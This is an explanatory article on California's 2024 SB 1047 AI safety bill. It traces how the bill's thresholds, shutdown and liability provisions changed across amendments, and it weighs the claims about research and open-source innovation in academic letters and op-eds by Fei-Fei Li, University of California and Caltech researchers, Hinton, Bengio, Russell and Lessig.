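# Academic letters and op-eds for and against SB 1047 and their claims about research and innovation

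## What SB 1047 required and how its text changed in 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

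Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and a group of University of California faculty and students argued that SB 1047 would damage academic and open research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, argued that it would not hamper innovation, as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. Much of the disagreement was about whom the bill covered and what it required of them. Both changed during the year, so an objection that was fair in April could be out of date by July. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended texts between March 20 and August 22.

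### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring how far off its output is and adjusting the weights slightly. Engineers measure the computation involved by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on additional data, which changes the weights again, normally for a small fraction of the original cost.

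After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, describes a trade-off in which independent experts can examine an open model, but people with bad intentions can alter it just as easily. Open-weight release was central to the fight over SB 1047 because several of the bill's duties concerned what other people might do with a model after its developer had released it.

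### Which models the bill covered

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses of the California Legislature, set out two ways for a model to become a "covered model".

One way for a model to be covered was for its initial training to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer estimated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. At 10^18 operations per dollar, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If computing became cheaper than that, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would fall below the cost threshold, and only larger models would qualify. In June 2024, the Assembly committee's staff estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. By that estimate, the bill covered no model then on the market.

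The other was fine-tuning on a very large scale. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties that went with it. Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Unmodified copies were derivatives too, as were copies combined with other software. (The enrolled wording has an odd gap here. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as one that stayed under the operations line but cost more than $10 million, so a cheaper fine-tune fits none of the listed descriptions unless someone has also altered the copy in another way.)

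The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported the bill, but its staff doubted that an original developer could vouch for a model across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put the training text of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, at 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). They compared this with OpenAI's guidance, which suggested that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour at about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth of that amount. A safe model might therefore become unsafe long before anyone else became its legal developer. The committee responded by having a state body reset both operations thresholds every year from 2027. Only the legislature could change the dollar figures, apart from an adjustment for inflation.

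### What developers had to do

The enrolled text required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called the kill switch. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every derivative under the developer's control.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an explanation of how the tests dealt with later modifications, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for following the protocol, review it every year, and publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

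Developers had more duties before releasing a model or using it, even internally, for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. They had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill forbade the use or release. Developers did not need official approval first. The committee's staff emphasized in June that the bill created no licensing regime, and the enrolled text contains no approval step either.

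From January 1, 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill defined an incident as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

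A few provisions reached beyond developers:

- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and had to be able to cut them off. The definition of a cluster started at 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about twelve days.
- Employees and contractors could take warnings to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner without retaliation, even about models too small for the bill to cover.
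- A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

### Critical harm, and who could sue

The duties all refer back to "critical harm", which the enrolled text defines narrowly and by scale. It covers:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where a model conducts the attack or supplies precise instructions for it;
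- mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a larger piece of software to which the covered model had not materially contributed.

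Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching the safety duties, and could seek civil penalties only if the breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, on or after January 1, 2026. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the cost threshold. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which the enrolled text did not make conditional on harm. The bill left existing law in place, so an injured person could still bring any negligence claim California already allowed.

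To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### The spring versions: certifying that a model is safe

The bill the Senate first examined worked quite differently. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, describes a scheme built around a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications by others. If so, the developer certified this under penalty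 of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the remaining duties. Otherwise, it had to put cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written protocol in place before training.

SB 1047 initially covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to such a model on common benchmarks. The bill had no cost threshold, and the second test worried people with small budgets because better algorithms may let a cheap future model perform like an expensive one from 2024.

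The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the "positive safety determination" became the "limited duty exemption" on April 16. The digest also now described developers as authorized, rather than required, to make the determination. The California Chamber of Commerce still called the arrangement a catch-22, since a developer had to judge a model before it existed, and concluded that the bill stopped companies from training frontier models altogether. The Chamber was right about the timing, but its conclusion went too far. A developer without the exemption could train a model under the safeguards and then test it to see whether it qualified, provided that no unreasonable risk ruled out training in the first place.

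The Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1.

### The June amendments: cost and shutdown

The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added the $100 million cost test and deleted the similar-performance test. It also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" and specified that the new phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

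THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), dated August 19, quotes a statement in which the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, still criticized the bill for covering models of "similar performance". That wording had been removed from the bill more than ten weeks before the article's date.

The definition of shutdown took longer to settle. Before June 5, it covered all copies and derivatives of a model on every computer in the control of "a person". On its face, that meant anybody's computer, so no developer could comply after publishing its model's weights. The June 5 text narrowed the phrase to computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, and added an exception for models under licences that the licensor neither negotiated nor granted case by case. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level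 AI Proposal* connects this exception to the worry that only closed models could comply. The Chamber of Commerce found the exception too hard to interpret.

The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition of shutdown, and its version went into the June 20 text. Shutdown now meant halting the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff told the open-source community that it need not worry. The drafting was still imprecise, because "controlled by a developer" appeared only after the derivatives. By August 22 the phrase also appeared after the covered model.

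The June 20 amendments also removed the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the model's risks. The fine-tuning threshold changed from a quarter of the original model's training compute to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The amendments also narrowed the definition of "developer" to whoever did the training. It had previously included anyone who created, owned or "otherwise has responsibility for" a model.

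### The August amendments

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on July 2, according to the law firm Foley (2024). The July 3 text allowed both the Labor Commissioner and the Attorney General to sue. The next substantial rewrite came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which approved the bill on August 15 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). The amended text appeared on August 19.

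The August changes addressed several of the developers' complaints. A plain statement of compliance replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury. The Frontier Model Division was eliminated and its work moved to the Attorney General and an existing agency, under a nine-member board with seats for two academics and someone from the open-source community. The Labor Commissioner lost the power to sue. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", which brought the bill close to existing law, since California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The ban on release now applied where a model "will", rather than "can", cause or materially enable a critical harm. The $10 million cost test for fine-tuning, which was not in the June text, was in place by August 22.

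Some changes made the bill stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and the ban on commercial and public use now also covered internal use.

The table sets the bill's progress beside the main academic writing on it.

| Date (2024) | The bill | Letters and op-eds |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| March 20 | Positive safety determination under penalty of perjury; no cost threshold | |
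| April 16 | Limited duty exemption takes its place | |
| May 21 | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 | |
| June 5 | $100 million cost test; "similar performance" goes; "reasonable assurance" | |
| June 20 | Exemption goes; new shutdown definition; fixed fine-tuning line | |
| July 3 | Labor Commissioner may also sue | |
| August 6 | July 3 text current | Li's op-ed in *Fortune* |
| August 7 | July 3 text current | Letter from Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell |
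| Mid-August | July 3 text in print; committee approves amendments on August 15 | Bengio's op-ed in *Fortune* |
| August 19 | Reasonable care; no perjury penalty; no Frontier Model Division; Attorney General alone may sue | |
| August 22 | Last amended text, with a $10 million test for fine-tuning | |
| August 28–29 | Assembly passes it 48–16, Senate 30–9 | |
| August 30 | Final text | Lessig's op-ed in *The Nation* |
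| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

Li and the four supporters were therefore arguing, a day apart, about the same version of the bill. It still had the perjury penalty, the Frontier Model Division and "reasonable assurance", and its threshold for fine-tuning did not yet include a cost test. The limited duty exemption was gone, and the June definition of shutdown had been added. The University of California group also wrote its letter that summer. It would be unfair to fault any of these authors for describing a provision that the legislature removed two weeks later, but a piece published in August can fairly be held to the June changes.

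### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16. The Senate voted again the next day and approved the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9, though LegiScan's *Comments* (2024) page lists 29 ayes. The bill went to the governor on September 9, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting chiefly to a test based on a model's size.

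Newsom later signed SB 53, a narrower safety law. Pho (2026) contrasts it with the vetoed bill in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On September 18, 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

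## The case against the bill by Fei-Fei Li and University of California researchers

On August 6, 2024, *Fortune* published an op-ed by Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and founder of ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that researchers used to build much of modern computer vision. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) called SB 1047 well-meaning and said she was not against governing AI. She argued that the bill would hurt everyone, especially the public sector, universities and the small firms she called "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the large technology companies. She offered to work with Scott Wiener on different legislation.

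Her argument breaks down as follows.

| Step in Li's argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| When someone misuses a model, the bill holds the original developer liable too | Reading of the bill |
| No developer can predict every use of a model | Factual claim |
| Developers will therefore hold back | Prediction |
| Every model above the threshold must have a kill switch | Reading of the bill |
| People will hesitate to build on a model that someone can shut down | Prediction |
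| Open-source work has produced innovations from GPS to the internet | Factual claim |
| Universities need open models for research and teaching | Factual claim |
| The bill will be a "death knell" for academic AI | Prediction |
| Academic models are below the threshold today | Factual claim |
| They would cross it if public investment grew | Conditional prediction |
| The bill does not address bias or deepfakes | Reading of the bill |
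| A good AI law would address them | Value judgement |

Li cited no study, survey or dataset for any of these steps. She did not quote the bill or name any researcher or company that had changed its plans because of it. She came closest to offering evidence when she credited the open-source community with GPS, MRI scanners and the internet. GPS is an odd example because the US military built it. A short op-ed has little room for references, but without them her argument rests on her reading of the bill and her experience of academic research.

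### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. She argued that no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", can foresee everything people will do with a model, so developers would protect themselves by doing less.

This follows only if developers are liable for misuse regardless of the precautions they took. If proper precautions protected them from liability, they would not have to predict every use. Li did not mention any standard of care, so a reader of the op-ed would assume there was none. She also assumed that the bill would apply to beginners and small firms, or at least frighten them.

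In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's first objection was that this part of the op-ed did not match his understanding of the bill. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, also disagreed with Li and called the bill a "light touch" first step.

### The kill switch

Li said that the bill required every model above the threshold to have a kill switch, a mechanism for shutting the program down at any time. She expected this to devastate the open-source community, because people who download models and build on them would write less code and collaborate less if they feared that someone might delete the program they were relying on.

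Li assumed that a company's power to shut down its model would extend to copies on other people's computers. If it did, a programmer who spent a year adapting a downloaded model to read medical scans could lose that work through no fault of their own, which is a sensible worry. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that defended the bill against several of its critics, found the bill's August 2024 wording ambiguous on whether the power extended that far.

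The Brookings commentary attributes to Li the argument that the provision would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after releasing it. Other critics did argue this, but Li's op-ed makes the somewhat different argument that a working shutdown switch would scare programmers away from using open models. The argument about control concerns the companies that might publish those models, and it assumes that they could not comply because no such switch can exist once other people hold the weights. An opponent of the bill could combine the two arguments by saying that a developer must either build a switch that drives users away or keep its model closed, but Li did not say this.

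No model then on the market was large enough for the bill to cover, so her prediction could only apply to programmers who would later work with larger models that nobody had yet published.

### How the harm would reach universities

Li thought open-source development was important to companies and "vital to academia". Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and she asked how universities could train the next generation of AI leaders without access to suitable models and data. She argued that academic researchers already had much less data and computing power than the large companies, and that the kill switch would discourage them further.

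Li argued that programmers would hesitate and developers would become cautious, but those effects fall far short of a "death knell". She did not estimate how many open models would disappear as a result, or how much university research depended on models large enough for the bill to cover. She also did not say whether she expected academics to lose models they already had or to miss out on later ones.

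Her argument also skips a step, in which a company decides not to publish its model. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described that step in a comment on a September letter that asked Governor Newsom for a veto. Jain wrote that the open-source community relies on language models trained by big organizations, and that the bill would make it far too risky for those organizations to publish the weights. This connects Li's point about liability to her point about universities, because a university laboratory cannot study a model if the company keeps the weights private for fear of a lawsuit. This seems a better argument than the one Li published, because it holds even if the kill switch does not cover downloaded copies. It is still a prediction about what a few large companies would do, and Jain offered no evidence for it either.

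### The threshold and public investment

Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. This limits her argument more than the op-ed's tone suggests. In 2024, the duties on developers of covered models did not apply to any university, so the bill could harm universities only through models made by others.

Li answered that if the country were to "rebalance investment in private and public sector AI", academic models would grow and the bill would start to regulate them. She had been urging President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards AI education and research. On her account, the bill would penalize universities if the policy she wanted succeeded.

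This prediction would come true only if governments spent much more on academic AI and a university, or a group of them, put enough of that money into training one model. Li gave no figures for either condition. She called the threshold arbitrary but did not suggest a better one.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that work on open software and open models, raised the same worry for a different reason. They wrote to Wiener on August 8 that academic institutions would soon pass the threshold because of advances in computing. Unlike Li's forecast, which was about government budgets, theirs assumes continued progress in hardware but no new public money, so different evidence would be needed to check it.

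### The harms that Li missed in the bill

Li found it most alarming that SB 1047 did not address "the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes". The bill's definition of critical harm supports her reading, since it is limited to very large-scale disasters, but whether the omission counts against the bill is a question of values.

A law about one danger is not usually flawed because it leaves another to other laws. To oppose SB 1047 for this omission, Li needed a further argument. She could have argued, for example, that the dangers it addressed were too unlikely to deserve a law, or that passing it would make a law on deepfakes harder to pass, but she argued neither. The op-ed does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that act on their own, so a reader cannot tell how seriously she took those dangers. She wrote that the bill failed to address "the very real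 issues it was authored to solve", but the harms she then named were not the ones Wiener wrote it to prevent.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, told Wiener on August 7 that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation and discrimination. A group of Californian academics held a similar view and also objected to the methods the bill relied on.

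### The statement by University of California researchers

The California Chamber of Commerce summarized the academics' statement in an article published the same week as Li's op-ed. The signers were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses (Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz), along with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from the University of Southern California and Stanford. Context Fund, a group that opposed the bill, published a collection of criticism titled *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*. It quotes an open letter that appears to be the same document and counts 43 signers from Californian academia, 21 academics from elsewhere and 6 people from industry. Neither organization named the people who drafted the statement.

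CalChamber was campaigning against the bill and chose which lines to quote. Its article lists the signers' concerns without their reasoning. It also describes SB 1047 as still requiring a "positive safety determination", which earlier amendments had removed, so the article is a more reliable source for the signers' objections than for the bill's contents.

On the economy, the signers wrote "We agree" that the bill would have broad negative consequences, hold back economic dynamism and weaken California's position as a centre of AI, which suggests that they were endorsing objections other people had made. CalChamber reports no evidence for these predictions, which are also outside the professional expertise of AI researchers. The signers weighed these predicted harms against benefits that they called "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". In a harsher sentence quoted by Context Fund,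 they called the bill "fundamentally wrongheaded" and said that it uses scientifically unfounded methods on problems that may not be real.

The rest of the statement offered what the signers called a "researcher-centric" view. They were concerned, among other things, that developers would release fewer open models and that research would suffer. Li predicted the same outcome, but CalChamber's summary does not tie it to a kill switch. Any duty that made publishing a model riskier could lead to it.

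They also objected to "the unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Risk forecasting here means estimating how likely AI is to cause kinds of disasters that have not yet happened. Capability assessment means testing what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. SB 1047's rules on releasing a model depended on these tests.

A well-known weakness of such tests is that they can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails with one set of instructions and tools might succeed with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. If the tests are as poor as the signers believed, a careful developer cannot be sure that its model is safe enough to release, and a court will struggle to decide whether the developer was careful. Brookings conceded much of the factual point, acknowledging that the capabilities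 of the largest language models are difficult to bring out fully and that industry practice was still developing.

The signers were better placed to make this factual claim about the state of a science than to predict California's economic growth. It is less clear what policy should follow from the claim. Lofgren, who also thought AI safety science was in its infancy, concluded that the legislature should put the bill aside for further study. Someone else could accept that the tests are poor and conclude that the companies building the models should have to improve them. The choice depends on a value judgement about who should bear the risk while the science is immature.

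The signers also worried about "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". CalChamber does not explain which carve-outs they meant. The most likely candidates are the threshold and the June amendment to the definition of shutdown. "Near-term" suggests that the signers accepted that the bill gave open models some protection in 2024 but doubted that it would last as models grew.

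Li's point about the threshold concerned models that universities might one day train themselves, whereas the carve-outs concern models that companies train and academics download. Even a laboratory with a tiny budget could be affected if the open models worth studying in 2028 were all above the threshold and their developers had stopped publishing them. The signers can use this point to answer anyone who says that the bill exempted universities or that it covered no existing model.

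### The letter from Caltech

Staff and alumni of the California Institute of Technology opposed the bill in a separate letter, "Caltech Personnel and Alumni: Opposition to SB 1047". In the sentence that Context Fund quotes, they called the bill a significant threat to "our ability to advance research" because it imposed "burdensome and unrealistic regulations on AI development". Li had made clear that academic models were below the threshold, but the quoted sentence does not specify whether the Caltech signers expected the bill to bind them directly or to cut off the models they used.

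Their other distinctive claim was that the bill demanded an unattainable level of certainty. Opponents of the bill often said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe. According to Brookings, the Caltech researchers called such confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that nobody could have this confidence but rejected the reading that the bill required it, because the bill's text when the letter appeared asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

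Li, the University of California group and the Caltech group all said that developers cannot know enough about their models, but for different reasons. Li argued that even a developer who understood a model perfectly could not foresee how other people would use it. The University of California signers blamed the tests, which research might improve. The Caltech group objected to the level of proof the bill required, which the legislature could address by changing a phrase. The August 19 amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" but did not make the tests more scientific.

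### Professors who asked for a veto

By September the bill's text was final. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* urged Newsom to veto the bill on the grounds that it would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses. The first three of its 228 listed names were Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, computer scientists at Berkeley. Yann LeCun of New York University, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also signed. The letter is a few paragraphs long. Its signers wanted regulation to be "grounded in evidence" but cited none for their own predictions. Many added comments, mostly a sentence or two long, and a few of the academics' comments contain arguments that Li did not make.

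Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which AI research needs, "including work on AI safety". If so, the bill would defeat its own purpose, because researchers outside the large companies find faults in AI systems by examining open models, and would find fewer if they had fewer models to examine. Jeremy Howard, an AI developer with a fellowship at Stanford, likewise thought that SB 1047 could make AI less safe by reducing transparency and collaboration. After the veto, The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* reported a related argument from Russell Wald, the executive director of Li's institute, that universities do most safety research and that a bill like SB 1047 would hinder their experiments. Somebody could check Wald's premise about universities by counting papers, while Gonzalez's comment is a prediction combined with a factual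 claim about what safety researchers need.

Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the same point as Gonzalez in almost the same words. One probably copied the other, or both worked from a shared draft, so their comments should not count as independent. Rao added that startups would leave California, the state would lose the next generation of technology, and its academic community would be "severely hobbled".

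Surya Ganguli, an associate professor at Stanford, credited open source with much of the innovation in the internet, operating systems and computer security, and asked the governor not to "make people scared to develop and release open source models". Fear could lead a small laboratory with no lawyer to withhold a model that SB 1047 would never have covered. A correct account of who was covered would not fully answer Ganguli's concern, because developers would have to hear it and believe it. Finding out whether he was right would require asking developers or watching what they did.

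Kenneth Stanley, a former computer science professor who had founded an AI company, applied the same idea to research in one of the comments that Context Fund collected. He expected researchers to feel unsafe trying out ideas because they might be held responsible for merely attempting to train a model, and he thought this could push AI research out of California. Unlike Li, he quoted the bill, noting that it imposed duties "before initiating training", when in his view a developer could do little to establish that a model was safe.

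William Wang, a professor of AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the only argument about university budgets. He wrote that SB 1047 would harm students and faculty on University of California campuses by "diverting resources away from core academic programs". He did not explain how this would happen, cite a provision of the bill, or give a figure. He may have expected the university to pay for complying with the bill, or been thinking of CalCompute, in which the university was to have a role.

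Ben Recht, an engineering and computer science professor at Berkeley, worried about the power of large companies. He saw no need for the bill and expected it to help those with the most resources. He said governments had already been lax in enforcing competition law, and the bill would make AI companies even more powerful. Li had touched on the same concern when she wrote that "little tech" would suffer.

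Several of these academics also thought that the law should regulate how people use AI models, not the models themselves. Ganguli asked the governor to "regulate use cases". Rao wanted rules for specific harms, such as deepfakes that impersonate people and self-driving car crashes, and Stanley proposed that models be used only for purposes for which they had been validated. Wald went furthest and said that nobody should govern AI technology itself, only its effects. This is a judgement about where the law should intervene, but it depends partly on the factual question of whether rules on use can stop a catastrophe in time, when the person misusing the model may already intend to break the law.

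## The case for the bill by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig

The day after Li's op-ed appeared, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom, Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas in support of SB 1047. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and "remarkably light-touch". They pointed out that it had no licensing regime, that developers would assess their own risks, and that a developer would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The point about strict liability bears on Li's claim that developers would have to answer for other people's misuse, though they did not mention her.

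Three weeks later, Hinton put more emphasis on enforcement. In a statement included in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, he praised the bill's "very sensible approach" and called for "legislation with real teeth". A light-touch law can still have teeth if it imposes few duties but the state can enforce them.

The four professors expected AI to make it easier to attack critical infrastructure and develop weapons, and thought that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain. They were still confident, based on their own expertise, that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify precautions, and they named no study or forecast.

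Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. Scott Aaronson, a professor of theoretical computer science who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, made a similar argument in September in *In Support of SB 1047*. He wrote that people who find serious harm from current AI unimaginable should not object to a liability regime, because it has significant consequences only if such harm occurs. Neil, a commenter on his blog, objected that companies would have to file safety plans in advance, which would be wasted effort if AI turned out to be harmless. Neil also expected companies to copy one another's plans, since doing what everyone else does is a good defence in court. Any flaw in one plan would then appear in all of them. The professors' reply works better for the bill's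 penalties, which required harm or an imminent threat, than for its protocols, tests and audits, which developers would have had to pay for whether or not harm occurred.

### Five reasons why the bill would not hamper innovation

Opponents had said that SB 1047 would hamper innovation and make startups leave California. The professors called this false and gave five reasons.

They began by saying that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which they described as out of reach "for all but the largest startups". They left out the separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning someone else's model. In the version of the bill then published, that threshold came to about $30 million of computing, at 10^18 operations per dollar, which is still a large sum for a startup.

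They then noted that large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures. If a company already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a law requiring those tests should add little burden. Later in the letter, however, they argued that the state could not rely on voluntary commitments because companies had "massive incentives" to behave otherwise. The more fully companies keep their promises, the less the law would burden them or change what they do. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, wrote that the existing guidelines were often inadequate and that, according to whistleblowers, some companies did not follow their own protocols. This could reconcile the two points, because the law would mainly burden companies that were not already taking adequate precautions.

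The professors also described SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, but did not name a law or provision. The comparison matters most for competitiveness, since a company that has to meet stricter rules abroad gains little by avoiding milder ones at home. It is less relevant to whether regulation slows innovation in general, because strict rules in several places could slow everyone down. It also does not address whether companies would move from California to another American state.

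Their fourth reason concerned companies leaving California. The bill covered every developer that did business in the state, wherever it was based, so a company could not avoid the bill just by moving its offices to Texas. It would also have to give up its Californian customers, and the professors thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. They considered only a complete withdrawal. A company might also stay in California and delay a particular model, or sell access to it without publishing the weights. The academic opponents feared that companies would withhold the weights.

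Their last reason was that safety checks would help the industry by building public confidence in AI. They wrote that the industry needed this confidence to succeed and was losing it, but they cited no poll. The checks would help innovation in this way only if people knew about them and trusted them, and if mistrust was holding companies back.

In the letter, the professors also credited deliberate effort by companies and governments with making aircraft and medicines safe, and blamed relaxed regulation for the failures at Boeing. They wrote that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers", a line that other supporters repeated. They would have preferred a federal law but saw state law as the remaining option, because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had recently ended Chevron deference, the practice by which judges accepted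 a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

The four did not mention universities, academic research, open source or open-weight models in the letter. Their point about the threshold covers models that a university trains, but not those it downloads. The omission is surprising because Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work freely. TIME, which obtained the letter exclusively, covered some of what was missing by reporting Wiener's account of the amendments already made for open-source developers.

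### Bengio's reply to Li

On August 15, Bengio discussed open models in a *Fortune* op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange. Li had published hers in the same magazine nine days earlier. Bengio repeated several points from the letter, and this time specified that the voluntary commitments were those companies had made to the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul.

Bengio welcomed the kill switch requirement that developers be able to shut their models down quickly, "but only if they are under their control". He said that the bill's drafters had made this exception so that open-source developers could comply. If his reading is right, the exception answers both Li's worry about programmers and the objection that no developer can shut down copies it has published.

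Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source who did not see it as "an end in itself". He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but they had no practical effect once the weights were public, and nobody could withdraw the weights. This harm is closer to the deepfakes that Li wanted a law to address than to the mass casualties covered by SB 1047. Bengio used the example to show that a release is irreversible, and argued that society had to act before much more capable models were public.

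He then conceded, as the four professors had not in their letter, that compliance would not be trivial for open models "much more advanced than those that exist today". It would take more than checking boxes, such as adding a line about illegal activity to the terms of service. He called policy for highly capable open models complex and argued that a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits, so that the decision did not fall to "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

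Bengio and the opponents both expected the bill to make some future open releases harder, which narrows the factual disagreement. Bengio thought this was appropriate for sufficiently dangerous models. He did not estimate how many models would be affected, how much the work would cost, or how often companies would respond by keeping their weights private. He did not discuss universities, and his only reply to Li's point that they need open models was that open source is not always good.

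Bengio thought that turning voluntary commitments into legal ones would "level the competitive playing field among companies". When testing is voluntary, a company that spends three months testing a model falls behind a rival that skips the tests and releases first. A legal duty makes both companies do the tests. Ben Recht, the Berkeley professor who asked for a veto, expected the bill to favour the companies with the most resources. They may have had different competitors in mind. Bengio's argument concerns companies large enough for the bill to cover, but a smaller company trying to join them might find the same duties more expensive relative to its size.

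In the op-ed, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, yet he also wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". Developers would have assessed their own risks at first, since the bill's text at the time did not require outside audits until 2028. But from the start, the bill would have legally required them to make these assessments and allowed a public official to sue them.

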